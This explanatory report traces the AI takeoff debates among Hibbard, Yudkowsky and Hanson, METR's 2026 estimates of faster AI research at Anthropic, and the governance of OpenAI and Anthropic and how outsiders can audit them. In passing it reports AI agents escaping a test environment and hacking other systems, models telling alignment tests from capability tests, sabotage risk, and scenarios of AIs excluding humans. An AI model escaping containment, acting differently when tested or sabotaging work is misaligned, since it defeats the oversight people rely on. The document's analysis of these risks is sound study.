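| No AI improves itself rapidly, and there is no "first" AI | "Where did this come from?" |
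| Anyone can give an AI any values, and doing so is easy | Denied ever saying so |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Thought they had to try, but never claimed it would be simple |
| AIs will differ in ways that officials can understand and the public should vote on | Accepted it |

Yudkowsky qualified the last assumption. He thought a vote made sense only if the public would gain more by overruling the builders than it would lose by overruling more competent people. Hibbard didn't compare the gain with the loss, and only repeated his warning about AIs that pursue profit or military victory.

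Someone who accepts all six assumptions will worry mainly about intentions. If AIs do what they are told, what matters most is who gives the orders, and an elected government can reasonably decide that. Competence is the main worry for someone who rejects all six, because voting on an AI's values is pointless if nobody knows how to give an AI values. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he did not worry about programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, which he might write off as "ordinary politics".

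### Whether AIs are tools

Hibbard expected an AI, unlike a tool such as a hammer, to have values and to plan how to satisfy them, even if its owners chose those values.

Some researchers still hold a stronger version of the assumption. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued that people should regard large models primarily as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. This description fits somebody asking a chatbot to summarise a subject, but it fits less well when a company gives an AI a goal and leaves it to work for hours. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated the behavior of the agents in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face,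 along with their collaboration and their reasoning, which a simple tool does not have.

### Hard and soft takeoff

In a message of 23 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted three days later, Goertzel explained why he thought the dispute depended mainly on takeoff speed. People who expected a hard takeoff thought somebody might have a radical insight into AI design, and the resulting system might then improve itself quickly. A soft takeoff would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he said was not very reassuring.

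Durant Schoon, another member of SL4, had already responded to Hibbard's proposals by writing that if people could not control an AI's rapid ascent in a hard takeoff, "No regulatory guidelines will be able to help us." The AI would have to guide itself, so its builders would first need to give it a deep understanding of human values.

Hibbard agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very quickly, but only "years or even decades" after the first intelligent machines, because he thought difficult technical problems would remain. He also thought an AI would need experience to acquire good judgement, as people do, and that a more intelligent machine might need more of it. He granted that if the rise was too fast for governments to react, there was no need to argue about regulation, because it would be too late.

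So Hibbard and Schoon roughly agreed about what to do in each case and disagreed about which case was likely. Goertzel's diagnosis, however, does not explain the whole disagreement. A slow takeoff would give officials time to act but would not make them wiser. Hibbard's happiness-seeking AI would have had the same flaw at any takeoff speed, although a slow takeoff would have given people a better chance of noticing it.

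Hibbard made a good guess that the first intelligent machines were decades away, but his reason for it was poor. He thought a program could not reason intelligently about horses until it had connected the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, but language models later learned to discuss them mainly from text.

No AI has yet gone from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours or days. For several years, companies have sold models that can converse and write programs, and people have had time to study and argue about them. That is closer to Hibbard's forecast than to Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that could take over its own improvement, and developers are only now getting close to building one.

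### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson thought a small team was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson argued that if insight and a head start were enough to take over the world, everybody should have worried about how friendly Engelbart's team was. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

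He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need supplies from one another. It is larger when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when each victory makes the next one easier. He wrote that anyone afraid that one competitor would dominate should encourage whatever narrows the gap. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

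Hanson also considered an AI project that finds 20 deep insights, each of which makes its system twice as effective and so helps it find the next. Together they would make the system 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that deep insights came in such numbers or so quickly.

If Hanson was right, a selfish developer would be one company among many, and its customers, competitors and courts could restrain it, so the character of any one team would matter much less. He compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who should have to show that they can pay for any harm their dogs do. Developers could buy insurance, and insurers who feared large claims would insist on tests. Developers worried about losing the race could buy shares in one another. None of these measures requires anyone to be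 a good person. By contrast, he thought that if a team planned to build an AI to take over the world, most people who believed it might succeed would treat the plan as an act of war, however kind the team said the AI would be.

This also explains why the two men saw the number of builders so differently. Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2000 that a world that had to trust a thousand teams would be doomed. That is true if a single failure can destroy everything. But a thousand teams are safer than one if no single AI can do that, because they can restrain each other.

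Yudkowsky's best reply was that Hanson had defended only half of his own position. Even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky argued, they might all get far ahead of people and then find it worthwhile to exclude them. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but institutions that protected their members' property have often taken property from outsiders.

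Hanson and Yudkowsky each got part of the next 18 years right. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Developers then made enormous progress by doing something quite like that. But much of the data was human writing, which fits Hanson's insistence that an AI would have to inherit a great deal of what people already know. Several companies also built similar systems at about the same time, as he had expected. Yudkowsky later admitted that deep learning, the method behind these systems, had advanced much faster and earlier than his position in the debate had implied.

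The assumption that power follows compute and that everyone has the same methods is partly right. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders, which supports Hibbard's claim that powerful organisations would get hold of important algorithms. But developers do have secrets worth keeping for a while. When METR examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Anthropic removed from the published report information that it said could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than they release. Wildeford also thinks they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

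### How fast AI is improving

The question of takeoff speed became more urgent on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

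*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI helping to build AI is the loop that Yudkowsky had added to Hanson's list, although people still work in it.

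In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

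Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one model had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66). Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress, but they don't show that the present acceleration will compound.

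Other people expect much slower change. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy and society over decades, because it takes time to develop methods, build products with them and get people to adopt those products. There is also evidence that AI is improving unevenly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a clear acceleration on several measures but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

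METR tested some of those tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. An AI that can't choose a worthwhile research project still needs a person to choose one, which could slow the loop.

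Slow adoption is less of a safeguard than it may seem, because the company that makes an AI can use it immediately, while a hospital may take ten years to buy it. If the danger comes from what happens inside the developer, it could arrive long before most of the economy has changed.

### What the pace does to checks

The developer keeps working during an inspection. The table shows how much progress the developer would make in that time under five invented assumptions, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace.

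| Assumed pace | Progress during a six-month inspection | Time needed for ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the earlier pace | 0.5 years | 10 years |
| Stays at 1.4 times that pace | 0.7 years | 7.1 years |
| Stays at twice that pace | 1.0 year | 5 years |
| Starts at twice and doubles every year | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Starts at twice and doubles every six months | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |

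Inspectors can still do useful work if AI progress doubles in speed and then holds steady, but if the speed keeps doubling, a government that takes two years to pass a law will be regulating systems that no longer matter much.

A delay of this kind has already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made about 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI R&D capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes evaluators' work more difficult.

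People who favour trusting the builders can argue that only somebody inside the company can react in time. But fast progress also gives the builders less time to understand each model before they use it to make the next one, and it makes their experience with older models a worse guide. If neither the inspectors nor the builders can keep up, the remaining option is to delay the next model until the inspection is finished.

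Like Hibbard, Robin Hanson once thought there was time to wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. People do know more now, but they may have much less time to use that knowledge.

### Values, inspection and votes

Hibbard never claimed that making an AI safe was easy, but his design assumed that one difficult part would happen on its own. He wrote that babies start with simple feelings about milk, warmth and smiles, and grow to love their mothers in a much richer way. He expected any truly intelligent AI to develop simple measures of happiness into a similarly rich understanding of human welfare. Schoon asked why that would happen, and why it would happen in the right way. By April 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on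 AGI*, Hibbard was starting from a written warning that specifying what humans value might be extraordinarily difficult.

Developers have since found it fairly easy to teach an AI what people value. Today's models can explain why drugging someone is a bad way to make them happy. But nobody has shown how to reliably get a model to act on that knowledge when it isn't being checked. Yudkowsky's warning to Hibbard about an AI that only appears to work is harder to dismiss now that METR has found recent models increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their ability.

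Yudkowsky was also right that officials could not read an AI's morality from its design. But he expected competent builders to be able to, and today they can't either. In the 2008 debate he recalled telling someone, "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good." Today's developers don't know how their AIs work, which weakens the case for deferring to them, because they lack much of the advantage in understanding that Yudkowsky thought they would have over an inspector.

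An outsider can still judge a developer's argument without being able to design a safe AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power is also more apt here than it was in 2003, because voters did not have to understand a reactor to decide against building more. He pointed out that Americans had decided through their political process to stop building new nuclear plants because they doubted that the plants were safe.

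The debate over what the public could usefully vote on has moved a long way towards Hibbard's position. Voters can understand how fast a company is developing AI and whether it should stop, even if they may not be able to choose between two theories of machine morality. AP's (2026) headline on METR's estimate mentioned "slowdown calls". Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version of METR's report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Even Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to halt the work, believes they can understand at least one thing about AI well enough to make a decision about it.

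## Whether developers' good intentions have lasted

When Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that he was not for sale, nobody was offering him much money. OpenAI and Anthropic later promised to put humanity ahead of profit, then raised tens of billions of dollars to build some of the world's most powerful AIs. Their histories show how the companies treated those promises once keeping them became expensive.

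### OpenAI's change from charity to company

OpenAI's founders said when they announced it in 2015 that they would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Because it was a non-profit, nobody could own shares in it. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Few companies make such a promise, but OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were, so an outsider would have trouble showing that it had broken the promise.

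In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, controlled by the non-profit, to pay for compute and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The founders had good reason to doubt that donations would be enough. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board earlier that year, told them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. Still, the limit would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became enormously valuable.

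The directors of OpenAI's non-profit kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they used it to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

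A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. That finding weakens the case that investors defeated a board worried about safety. The directors had a clear legal right to choose the chief executive, but it did them little good once the staff could take their skills elsewhere. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the board was in a poor position to judge whether the product was safe.

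### The promise of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI started a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, to use over four years. Unlike most promises about safety, this one specified an amount. But it was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI kept buying more compute. If its total later grew eightfold, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the new total.

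The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

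Adding up the team's computing hours would have been enough to check this promise, but no outsider could see OpenAI's records. The public found out only because the people in charge left and complained. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him a reason to think well of his new employer, but he complained publicly and OpenAI never published figures to refute the complaint.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

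In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its profit-making arm into an ordinary company that the non-profit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement it completed that October, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company and could appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The arrangement also removed the limits on investors' returns. Most of the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

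Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose for which he gave it money. He had given $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial gave a court its best chance to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. But on 18 May 2026 the jury rejected the claims without ruling on their merits, because Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The nine jurors were unanimous and took less than two hours (Michigan Public, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it.

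OpenAI had argued that the time limit for suing began to run long before. According to Schrager, a reporter for the *Daily Journal*, it said that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that its profit-making arm dated from 2019. The deadline suits a promise broken on a particular day but works badly for one that weakens over a decade, because an early complaint looks petty and a late one may miss the deadline.

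### Anthropic's argument for joining the race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic has called this "a calculated bet". Yudkowsky had defended the leading AI projects similarly in 2003, though he wanted the most competent builders in front, while Anthropic's argument is mainly about care.

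Anthropic now uses the same reasoning to explain why it won't promise to stop if its rivals don't. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

An example with invented numbers illustrates when this argument holds. Suppose three careless developers each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one careful developer has a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 13.3%. If the careful developer stops and the others' chances stay the same, the total risk falls to 11.5%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the other three then become more dangerous, with each one's chance rising above about 4.6%.

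So the argument depends on how much a careful developer improves the behavior of the others. As some evidence that it does, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But a strong competitor also pushes its rivals to move faster, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### A trust to protect the mission

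Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's governance from the inside and chose a different design. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. The law doesn't fix how much weight each gets. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, a majority.

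The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, but a vacancy left its directors unable to outvote the others on their own. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October, lists seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

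The agreement that governs the Trust is not public either, so outsiders can't read the terms on which somebody might dissolve it.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale also gave the company's seven founders another layer of control. They would together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November.

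| Who holds the votes | What they control | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of directors | No fixed end |
| The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% of votes on most other matters | When fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of those votes | No fixed end |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if most of the founders can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. These rules protect Anthropic well against an investor who wants it to care less about safety and more about profit, but they do much less to protect the public if the founders themselves change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the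 employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Giving employees a formal part in overruling the trustees is a strange lesson to draw from the events of 2023, when staff with valuable shares helped defeat OpenAI's board.

Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good general governance body but not a specialist in AI safety. Its four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be excellent judges of whether Anthropic's leaders are honest, but judging whether a model is safe takes a different skill, and they would have to get much of their information from the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic also used an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

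Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which is good evidence that they are not mainly after money. Each has about 240 million shares, so at the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic estimated before the sale, each would still keep between $3.4 billion and $3.7 billion. The company's bills may matter more than the founders' wealth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its commitments to pay for compute at $895.4 billion, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. A company with such obligations can't easily stop selling better models, however sincere its founders are.

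### Rewriting the safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels and promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous ones. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. The company could revise the policy at any time, but many readers took the pause requirement as a firm promise to stop.

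Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026. In October 2024 it admitted several failures to follow the first version exactly. Its latest tests had been three days late, for example, and some had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Disclosing the delay is some evidence of good faith, since the company could easily have kept quiet about it.

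Anthropic's May 2025 change to its stricter security standard is harder to excuse. The standard was meant to prevent model theft, but it already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it weakened the standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect and had to meet it.

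On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The old policy required whatever safeguards would keep risk at an acceptable level. The new one lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

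Anthropic gave several reasons. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. By the time it finished a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help make biological weapons, more powerful models were available. Governments had done less than it had hoped. It also thought that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

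The problem with the tests is real, but it doesn't obviously support the change. If a developer can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it has at least as much reason to pause as before. Anthropic said that it had been cautious in unclear cases and added the safeguards anyway. It could manage the safeguards needed so far, but it did not want to promise to take on the burden of future ones. Firstpost quotes Anthropic's statement to Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

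OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each developer's promise depends on what the others do, one careless company can free the others from theirs.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay if it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because OpenAI and Google are close competitors, the promise may never apply. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for dramatically faster research, based on what it expected of future models, but it was not clearly ahead of its competitors.

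Some of the later changes placed more constraints on the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that other developers are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments that it judged reasonable itself. He still thought that canceling the promises openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

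### Promises the developers kept

OpenAI's and Anthropic's broken promises attract more attention than the ones they kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) tried to count both. It covers the eight commitments that 15 companies made to the US government in 2023, and that Apple joined in 2024, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and gave companies credit for actions that public information confirmed.

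OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little above half. The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero. These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that never described it would get no credit, and a company could earn a high score by publishing a great deal. OpenAI's promise of compute was not among the eight commitments, so what happened to that promise did not affect its score.

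Developers have also volunteered bad news. OpenAI disclosed its agents' hacking in 2026, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In late 2025 Anthropic promised to publish a report on the sabotage risk of each new model clearly stronger than its best one at the time, and it published the first in February 2026. It admitted then that ruling out a dangerous level of ability was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its stock-market filing.

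On 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods to keep criminals from using them. Their joint statement described no immediate threat to the public, but both companies now planned to switch to newer encryption standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

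A well-meaning developer would do this, so it is some evidence that the companies' intentions have not collapsed. But it was also in their interest, because they depend on the same encryption as everybody else, and a reckless announcement would have invited the government to restrict them. *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. In their statement, the companies restricted access to the findings and promised new safeguards, but did not announce a pause.

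The promises that developers have kept were mostly promises to disclose information. Publishing a report on sabotage or warning a government takes some staff time and may cause embarrassment, while pausing a model or giving up a fifth of its compute could make a company fall behind its competitors. A good record on disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop if safety required it.

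### Bad faith, competition and changes of mind

A developer may break a promise because it never meant to keep it, because competition from rivals made it too hard to keep, or because it learned something that made the promise look mistaken. An outsider with enough access could test these explanations, since they lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | Bad faith | Competition | Reasoned change of mind |
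|---|---|---|---|
| Private records from the time of the promise | Leaders doubt that they will keep it | Leaders mean it | Leaders mean it |
| When the developer drops it | As soon as it costs anything | When rivals threaten to overtake | When new evidence arrives, even without a rival nearby |
| Later revisions | Nearly all make things easier for the developer | Burdens shrink where rivals don't share them | Some make things harder for the developer |
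| After rivals accept the same rule | The developer finds another excuse | It restores the promise | It restores the promise only if that answers its reasons |

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought to light private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November 2017. He wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because it would be a lie if they became a company three months later. The notes show that he doubted the promise while OpenAI was still asking people to believe it, and that he was uneasy about lying. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the notes out of context, and published messages showing that in 2017 Musk had also wanted a for-profit OpenAI, with himself in control.

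OpenAI's need for money explains its profit-making arm fairly well, since the company gave that reason at the time and then spent billions on compute. Its failure to give its safety team the compute it had promised looks worse. OpenAI made that promise in July 2023, when ChatGPT had already started the race to build powerful AI and the company's leaders knew how scarce compute was. It never announced that research had shown the team needed less. Records of the team's requests, and of who refused them and why, would show whether OpenAI had ever set the compute aside.

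Anthropic's change looks more like a response to competition, mixed with some honest rethinking. It explained the change publicly and made it before the promise required a pause. But a developer would have reason to announce such a change early whether it had changed its mind or expected to break its promise and wanted to avoid a scandal. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a forecast about its rivals, which is harder for outsiders to check than an event.

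Anthropic has promised to match its own recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. The best test of its intentions will be how it responds if a law or an agreement makes every leading developer meet the same standard, because competition would then no longer be a good excuse for resisting it. In the meantime, its lobbying spending and the details of the bills it supports or opposes are useful evidence.

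The right remedy also depends on the explanation. Replacing a dishonest leader may help if the problem is bad faith, but it does little about competition, because an honest successor would face the same rivals and compute costs. Rules that bind every developer would make it easier for the honest ones to keep their word. If a developer has changed its mind for considered reasons, the public needs someone else to judge whether those reasons are good enough. Anthropic now similarly recommends in its own policy that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

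## Whether outsiders can check what a developer does

Third parties can judge a developer's reasons only if they see the evidence behind them, but that evidence may help someone else build the same AI. This problem came up on LessWrong around 2011, when a commenter challenged the Singularity Institute's critics to explain how anyone could verify the trustworthiness of "nine people in a basement". A critic came up with a list in about a minute. The Institute could open its finances, pay independent experts to review its work, publish a roadmap and admit when it missed a goal, and let outside experts examine a seed AI before switching it on.

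Others replied that most of these measures would show that the Institute was doing something, but not that it was doing the right thing. A team that was 99% competent might be worse than a hopeless one, because it might create a dangerous, rapidly improving AI a few years earlier. Examining the AI itself would address the danger, but one commenter could not think of a way to do that without risking a leak of how to build it, and preferred to take a chance on people in a basement who at least knew there was a problem. The commenter added that if making an AI friendly turned out to be largely separate from making it intelligent, the Institute could publish its safety work and keep the rest secret.

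### Claims that somebody can test

In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Developers had already issued many statements of ethical principles, and the paper was about how they could make claims specific enough for others to check. An auditor with a company's records could check a promise of compute like OpenAI's, but nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to take safety seriously. Brundage and his colleagues recommended ten ways to make such checks possible, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, and precise measurement of compute.

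Developers have since started to write longer arguments for outsiders to examine. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, METR again read the unredacted text and judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

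A careful reader can find mistakes in a developer's report without running any tests. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it noticed that the company had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR found that this was probably happening at Anthropic.

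METR still agreed in May that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer with only the developer's evidence is in a weak position, and METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

Suppose an outsider thinks a developer's report is equally likely to be sound or misleading, and expects a reviewer to endorse 90% of sound reports. If the reviewer sees only what the developer selects and would endorse 60% of misleading reports, an endorsement raises the outsider's confidence that the report is sound from 50% to 60%. If the reviewer can look for contrary evidence and would endorse only 10% of misleading reports, an endorsement raises it to 90%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates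 why the reviewer's access matters as much as the verdict.

Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. In January 2026 he and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor a company continuously and can detect deliberate deception. Rival countries would need that level of assurance before they relied on a treaty.

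Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a balance sheet because accountants agree on what a profit is. AI auditors can check a company's compute or survey results in the same way, but when they endorse a claim that a model is safe, they are giving an expert opinion.

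### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has worked with Anthropic under several different arrangements. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company and ran a few tests of its own. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much further.

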